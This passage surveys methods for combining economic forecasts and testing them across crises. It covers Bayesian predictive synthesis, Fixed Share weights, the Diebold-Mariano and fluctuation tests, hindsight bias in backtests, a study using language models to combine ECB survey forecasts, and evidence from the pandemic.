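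A variant of Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) combined forecasts of the pound's exchange rate against the dollar from seven simple economic models. It used the models' average forecasts instead of their full densities, which made it much faster. It beat standard BPS on point and density forecasts at every horizon from one to twelve months.

The usual benchmark for exchange rates is a random walk, which predicts no change. The new combination was slightly worse than the random walk at short horizons and gave better point forecasts only beyond nine months. Fan and colleagues scored it on the 100 months up to June 2017, so the test begins around March 2009. The pound's fall in autumn 2008 was in the training data, so the comparison supports more flexible coefficients in the years after the crisis but doesn't test them during its worst months.

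Fan and colleagues also put the same flexible coefficients into the seven economic models themselves and tested them over a period that began in November 2000 and included the whole crisis. At the four horizons in their main tables, each model had a higher log score than the random walk, by 2 to 6 points over about 200 months, and a root mean squared error up to 3 per cent lower. They give no separate results for 2008.

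### Weights that depend on the outcome

One forecaster may be reliable about ordinary growth and another about deep recessions. A linear pool with fixed weights cannot use this difference, because each forecast's weight stays the same across the whole distribution. Another branch of BPS lets the weights vary with the outcome, so one density can shape the centre of the combined forecast and another its tails.

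Johnson and West proposed bell-shaped weights for this purpose in 2025. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, show that these weights can fail in two ways. First, each model's weight has a maximum, and the maxima sum to one. If one model's weight can reach 0.7, another's can never exceed 0.3, even in the region where that other model is the only good forecast. Second, when the data also determine the width of the bell, the estimated width can be so large that the weight is practically constant, which reduces the combination to the ordinary linear pool.

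Matano and Irie replace the bell shape with weights that depend on the models' relative scores in each region and can approach 0 or 1. They simulated outcomes for which one density was correct in the centre and another in the tails. The next table shows the average log scores.

| Observations used to learn the weights | Linear pool | Bell-shaped weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.500 | −2.626 | −2.531 |
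| 100 | −2.486 | −2.529 | −2.482 |
| 1,000 | −2.499 | −2.501 | −2.469 |

With 100 observations, or 25 years of quarterly data, the new weights were hardly better than the linear pool. With 1,000, they gave the outcomes a density about 3 per cent higher than the pool did. Each figure comes from a single simulated data set, so small differences may be due to chance. In another simulation, one density was meant for negative outcomes and the other for positive ones, but both had the wrong centre and spread. The new weights then clearly beat the linear pool, even with 10 observations. The bell-shaped weights did almost as well, so much of the gain probably came from correcting the bias in each density, which both methods do.

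The example with centre and tails is closer to the problem of forecasting a financial crisis, but half of its simulated outcomes fell in the tails, whereas the Great Recession provided only six quarters of data. Matano and Irie's application to real data concerns film revenues, and their weights do not drift over time. The method could in principle reserve the lower tail for a model with credit spreads, but a forecaster in 2007 would have had very few observations from which to learn that that model belonged there.

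## How far can results from one crisis be trusted?

Most tests of forecasting methods average errors or scores over a long sample, so a few crisis quarters can decide the result. Suppose two methods, A and B, both have a squared error of 1 in each of 94 ordinary quarters. In each of six crisis quarters, A's squared error is 25 and B's is 16. Over all 100 quarters, B's MSFE is 1.90, which is 22 per cent lower than A's 2.44, and the whole difference comes from the six crisis quarters.

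A method can have the lower MSFE even if it is less accurate in most quarters. If B's squared error in ordinary quarters is 1.5 instead of 1, A is more accurate in 94 of the 100 quarters, but B still has the lower MSFE (2.37 against 2.44). If the crisis had lasted five quarters instead of six, A would have had the lower MSFE, so the ranking depends on the length of the recession, which is unrelated to the quality of either method.

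### Is the average difference more than luck?

Economists usually check this with a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. For each quarter, they subtract one method's squared error from the other's. They then divide the average difference by its standard error:

$$d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2, \qquad DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of quarters, and $\hat\omega^2$ is the variance of the differences plus an allowance for correlation between nearby quarters. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

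In the first example, the difference is 9 in six quarters and 0 in the other 94, so the average is 0.54. If we ignore correlation between quarters, the test statistic is 2.5 and B's advantage looks significant. But the six quarters were consecutive, and a method that does well in one quarter of a crisis will probably do well in the next. A standard correction for correlation over up to five quarters lowers the statistic to 1.3, which is far from significant. Even this figure is unreliable, because the formula works well only with many separate episodes and the sample contains just one.

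Averaging over a long sample can also hide real differences between periods. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021), a review of this literature, gives an example from US inflation. Forecasts by the Federal Reserve and the SPF were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades. These errors cancelled over the whole sample, and a conventional test found no sign of bias in either set of forecasts, with p-values of about 0.8. A version of the test applied to one stretch of years at a time rejected unbiasedness for both.

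### When did one forecast beat the other?

The fluctuation test of Giacomini and Rossi (2010) is used to find when one forecast was better than another, rather than whether it was better on average. It calculates the average difference in squared errors over a window of, say, 20 quarters and divides it by its standard error. It repeats this for every window in the sample and takes the largest absolute value. The largest of many values will often be high by chance, so the test needs a higher critical value than 1.96, about 3.2 when the window is a fifth as long as the sample.

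In the example of methods A and B, the statistic is zero in windows without the crisis and about 2.9 in windows that contain all six crisis quarters. This is closer to significance than the average was, and it shows that the methods differ in the crisis quarters, but the difference could still be due to luck.

In real data, a gain in forecast accuracy can be short-lived. In theory, the gap between two countries' interest rates predicts their exchange rate. Rossi compared forecasts of the pound-dollar rate based on this theory with those from a random walk. Over the whole sample, their MSFEs were almost equal, at 0.0249 and 0.0245. According to the fluctuation test, the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Researchers call such episodes "pockets of predictability". A forecaster who adopted the model because of its record in the 1980s would have gained nothing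 later.

Rankings can also reverse around a single crisis. The Federal Reserve underestimated the severity of the Great Recession less than the SPF did, but Rossi found that the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery more. A test that ends in mid-2009 would therefore favour the Federal Reserve more than one that continues for several years.

The fluctuation test is little help in choosing a method in real time. Rossi used it to compare the SPF's year-ahead density forecasts of US growth with those from a VAR with stochastic volatility. The forecasts performed similarly in the early 2000s, but the SPF's became better close to the financial crisis. However, each window covered 30 quarters and was centred on the date being assessed, so the value for the end of 2008 depends on data up to 2012. That window also contains far more ordinary quarters than crisis ones.

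A gain in forecast accuracy may appear and disappear even if no relation in the economy changes. In the earlier example, growth falls by 2 points for each 1-point rise in credit spreads. Suppose the other disturbances have a variance of 4. In calm years, changes in spreads have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the MSFE is 4.00 for a model that includes them and 4.04 for one that does not. In a crisis, the standard deviation rises to 1, and the MSFE is 4 with spreads and 8 without. Including spreads therefore reduces the MSFE by 1 per cent in calm years and 50 per cent in a crisis, although the coefficient is the same. Rossi recommends testing forecasts directly, because changes in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for changes in its accuracy.

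The choice of window is a weakness of the fluctuation test. A long window dilutes a short crisis, while a very short one makes the test unreliable. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, propose a scan test that searches for any stretch of 6 to 12 months in which one forecast did better, at any horizon from 1 to 24 months, instead of fixing the length in advance. The search covers 34,776 combinations of period and horizon in only 215 months of data, so they simulate how large the best result would be by chance and use that as the critical value. In their simulations, existing tests found a difference far too often in stretches this short.

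All these tests allow for luck within a sample. They can't show whether the next crisis will resemble the last one.

### How hindsight gets into a test

A forecasting test on past data should use only what a forecaster could have known at the time. Using revised data is the best-known way to break this rule, and the revisions to growth in 2008 show how much it can matter. Seasonal adjustment is a less obvious way, because the usual methods smooth each month's figure using the months on both sides of it. An adjusted figure for September 2008 may therefore depend on what happened the following winter. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using unadjusted data wherever possible. UK consumer prices suit such a test because the statistics office has not revised the index since 1996.

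It is harder to keep test-period outcomes from influencing the choice of settings. A researcher who tries several forgetting factors and reports the one that did best in the test period has used the outcomes to choose the method, which can create a large apparent gain. In the example of methods A and B, the standard error of the difference, after the correction for correlation, is 17 per cent of A's MSFE. If a researcher tries ten independent settings that are really no better than A, each with a standard error of that size, the best will look about 27 per cent better on average, which is more than B's apparent advantage. In practice, different settings give similar forecasts, so the bias is smaller, but it grows with the number of settings tried and with the share of the result that comes from a few quarters.

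The remedy is to choose the settings again at each date, using only earlier outcomes. Chen and colleagues did this for the individual forecasts by comparing 49 pairs of settings on the latest 48 months of known inflation. Some accuracy is lost because 48 months of data may lead to the wrong choice, but a real forecaster would face the same limitation.

Researchers cannot remove hindsight from their choice of models, such as Del Negro and colleagues' decision to include one with financial frictions. A fairer test would include every model a careful forecaster would have considered in 2007, but nobody can list those models now without knowing which ones proved useful.

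Selective publication works in a similar way across many researchers. Rossi repeats an example from Halbert White about a stock-market newsletter. A swindler tells half the recipients that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week, the swindler drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and splits the rest in the same way. If the list starts with 1,024 people, one of them will have seen ten correct predictions after ten weeks, and may be willing to pay for the eleventh. Journals can produce the same effect without any dishonesty if they mostly publish methods that beat the benchmark, because readers can't tell how many other methods researchers tried.

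Some evidence suggests that published gains fade. Rossi cites research by Sullivan, Timmermann and White, who found that the performance of some rules for trading shares disappeared soon after publication. The rules may only have been lucky, or investors may have removed the profit by adopting them. The second explanation is less plausible for forecasts of GDP growth, because investors can't prevent a recession by trading on a forecast of it. If a method's advantage in forecasting growth disappears after publication, the more likely reason is chance or a change in the economy.

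### Can a language model be tested on past years?

Hindsight is an especially serious problem with language models, because their training text may contain the outcomes. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, Ren and Wang (2025) asked Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba, to combine the forecasts in the ECB's survey. They gave it recent forecasts by each expert and the actual values for the past three quarters. They instructed it to give more weight to experts with a good record, correct for the experts' tendency to react late, and take recent trends into account. Qwen returned a single number, which could lie outside the range of the experts' forecasts.

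Across GDP growth, inflation and unemployment, Qwen's errors one year ahead were about 11 per cent smaller than those of the plain average (p = 0.016). Two years ahead, they were 6 per cent smaller, which could easily be chance (p = 0.418). The year-ahead gain was largest for GDP growth, at about 23 per cent, with no clear gain for inflation. DeepSeek, another language model, had errors 8 per cent smaller than the plain average one year ahead, which was only weakly significant, and 13 per cent larger two years ahead.

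The prompt also named the date of the forecast. If a model was trained on text from the 2020s, its training data almost certainly included many accounts of the 2009 recession and may have included the growth figures. Given a date in 2009 and a set of optimistic forecasts, the model could produce a lower number without having learned anything about the experts. Telling it to ignore later events wouldn't solve this problem, since nobody can check which parts of its training influenced the answer. Ren and Wang do not test whether the model used such later information.

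The results do not look like perfect recall, because a model that reproduced the published figures would have done as well two years ahead as one year ahead and would have improved the inflation forecasts too. But a vague association between a date and bad economic news could still help with some variables and not others.

The model also had more recent data than the experts. In an example that Ren and Wang print, it forecasts the fourth quarter of 1999 after receiving the actual value for the third quarter, 3.1 per cent. Nobody making a year-ahead forecast for the fourth quarter could have known that figure. Growth changes slowly in most quarters, so knowing the previous value is a large advantage over experts who had to forecast a year earlier. Similarly, Liu and Vasnev's corrected averages lost most of their gains when they did not use the latest error.

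Ren and Wang's error measure is a further weakness. They divide each error by the actual value and take the logarithm. If growth is 0.1 per cent, a miss of half a percentage point counts as an error of 500 per cent. If output falls, the ratio is negative and has no logarithm, so the measure cannot be computed for the quarters that matter most in a crisis. When they used absolute errors instead, the year-ahead gain for GDP growth fell from 23 to about 12 per cent and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

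The gain also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ren and Wang removed any one of the three instructions, the gain shrank from 11 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent and was not significant. They read this as evidence that all three instructions are useful. But if they chose the full prompt after trying several versions on the same data, picking the best one would also have biased the 11 per cent figure upward.

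A fair test would use only outcomes from after the model's training text ends. For a model whose text ends in December 2024, that leaves seven quarters of growth data by the end of 2026, too few to establish a gain of 11 per cent. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 2007 and test it on the financial crisis, although much less digital text exists from that period. They could also remove the dates and rescale the numbers, but a distinctive series of figures may still identify the period. Until someone runs such a test, the study provides little evidence of how a language model would have combined forecasts in 2008.

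### The pandemic as a second test

Economists designed most of the methods they tested on 2008 before the pandemic and the inflation of 2021–2023, so these later episodes can test those methods without the same hindsight. But two crises are very few. If two methods are equally good in crises, there is a 50 per cent chance that the same one will win both of the first two. It would have to win six in a row before the probability of such a streak fell below 5 per cent.

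Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2022), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, tested several ways to improve nowcasts and forecasts of growth from models that use both monthly and quarterly data, including combining the models. For the United States, the best method was to adjust each forecast by an amount similar to the models' errors during the financial crisis and the recovery from it. This adjustment brought the nowcasts for the first quarter of 2020 closer to the actual figure.

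The same adjustment then implied a very slow recovery, like the one after 2009, but output rebounded almost at once. Models underestimated the sudden collapse in both crises, but the recoveries differed. Other methods that assume persistence had the same difficulty, including Liu and Vasnev's corrected averages and the version of Hiraki and colleagues' model that had forecast GDP better in 2008–2009.

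The pandemic also forced economists to decide how to treat observations far more extreme than any in their samples. In *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2022) let the size of the disturbances jump in the first months of the pandemic and then decline gradually, and they estimate the size of the jump and the speed of the decline from the data. This reduces the influence of the extreme months on the coefficients. If growth was 3 per cent in 39 quarters and −30 per cent in one, the plain average is 2.2 per cent. If the disturbance in the extreme quarter had a standard deviation ten times the usual one, that quarter should get a hundredth of the usual weight, which raises the estimated mean to 2.99 per cent.

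Deleting the extreme months would give almost the same mean. Lenza and Primiceri found that this may be acceptable for estimating coefficients but is a poor way to forecast, because it greatly understates uncertainty. This agrees with the evidence from 2008, when stochastic volatility helped more consistently than drifting coefficients.

### Moving weights after 2020

The evidence on weights comes from Chen and colleagues, who combined three forecasts of monthly UK consumer price inflation. The univariate forecast uses only past inflation, the macro forecast uses 36 economic and financial series, and the micro forecast uses statistics on individual price changes, calculated from about 90,000 price quotes a month. The macro and micro forecasts come from a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

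They set the weights with a version of Fixed Share, an algorithm that Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998. With $K$ forecasts, the weight on forecast $k$ after an absolute error of $\ell_t^k$ is

$$v_t^k \propto \left[(1-\alpha)\,v_{t-1}^k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right]\exp(-\eta\,\ell_t^k)$$

The exponential term lowers the weight of a forecast after a large error, as in Hedge. The term in brackets first takes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the forecasts, so a forecast with a long run of bad results can still recover. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 and $\eta$ to 0.5.

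Suppose three forecasts have weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and errors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. After one month the weights are 0.77, 0.12 and 0.11. If the same errors recur every month, the second forecast's weight takes twelve months to exceed the first's. Year-ahead forecasts take another year, because their outcomes are known only a year later. During this delay the algorithm moves the weights towards equality, so the weight on any year-ahead forecast stays between 7 and 86 per cent.

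The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points of monthly inflation.

| Horizon and period | Univariate | Macro | Micro | Fixed Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, 2015–2019 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.147 |
| 6 months, 2020–2024 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.340 | 0.351 |
| 12 months, 2015–2019 | 0.156 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| 12 months, 2020–2024 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
| 24 months, 2015–2019 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.227 | 0.172 |
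| 24 months, 2020–2024 | 0.581 | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.427 |

The best single forecast changed between periods and horizons, but the combination was never more than 4 per cent behind it in these rows. Across all 24 horizons, the combination's errors were on average 1.2 per cent larger than the univariate forecast's before 2020 and 16 per cent smaller afterwards. Combinations are meant to provide this kind of protection when conditions change, with little loss of accuracy in calm years.

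None of the individual forecasts predicted the 2021–22 rise in inflation a year ahead, so no weighted combination of them could have. Even with Fixed Share, the six-month error more than doubled after 2020. The gains came mainly as inflation fell in 2023–24, when the univariate model predicted that it would stay high and the micro forecast predicted a gradual fall. In 2008, too, changing the weights could help only after the models had begun to disagree.

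The contribution of the moving weights is less clear. The average weight on the micro forecast rose from 0.21 before 2020 to 0.41 afterwards at the six-month horizon, but only from 0.32 to 0.36, close to an equal share, at twelve months. Chen and colleagues mainly compare the combination with the univariate forecast, not with a plain average of the three forecasts, which might have done nearly as well at twelve months.

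Some hindsight also remains in the choice of forecasts. A forecast could enter the combination only if it beat the forecasts already chosen, either in a short stretch or over the full sample. Chen and colleagues ran this check on data from 2007 to 2024, including the months they then used to judge the combination, so a forecaster in early 2020 could not have run it. Letting a forecast qualify on either test also raises the chance of a false pass in one comparison from 5 per cent to as much as 10 per cent.

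The gain from the price data is also fragile. After 2020, combining the univariate and macro forecasts gave errors 13 per cent smaller than those of the univariate forecast alone, and adding the micro forecast reduced them by a further 2.9 per cent. This extra gain disappeared when Chen and colleagues included more statistics on price changes, such as the time since each price last changed. They attribute the loss to overfitting, which is plausible with so few months of data. These results therefore support combining different kinds of forecast more strongly than they support using price data.

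Chen and colleagues also compared the combination with a single machine-learning model that used all the predictors. The combination was better by an average of about 20 percentage points before 2020 and 4 afterwards. With short samples, the estimation error in one large model can outweigh the information lost by keeping the forecasts separate.

### Growth in Singapore

*Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) uses about seventy variables from 1990 to mid-2023 to nowcast GDP growth in Singapore, a small economy that depends heavily on trade. The thesis compares several kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and regressions that shrink unimportant coefficients. The best kinds typically had errors 40 to 60 per cent smaller than those of simple benchmarks, and combining the strongest models reduced the errors further. The combinations included a plain average and two schemes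 that adjust the weights over time.

The weights cover 26 quarters, from the start of 2017 to mid-2023, and the most extreme of these fell during the pandemic. In such a sample, large reductions in error are easier to achieve than they seem. One of the benchmarks is a random walk, which predicts that growth will be the same as in the previous quarter. Suppose growth is 1 per cent, then −10, then 10, then 1 again. The random walk misses by 11, 20 and 9 points. A forecaster who uses no data and predicts 1 per cent every quarter misses by 11, 9 and 0 points, which gives a root mean squared error 42 per cent lower than the random walk's.

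The thesis also compares the models with stronger benchmarks, including a dynamic factor model and official projections, so weak benchmarks can't explain the whole result. But nowcasts can use some data from the quarter they estimate, which the year-ahead forecasts of 2008 could not. The Singapore results support combining good models to track a collapse while it is happening, but they give much less reason to expect the same models to predict one a year ahead.
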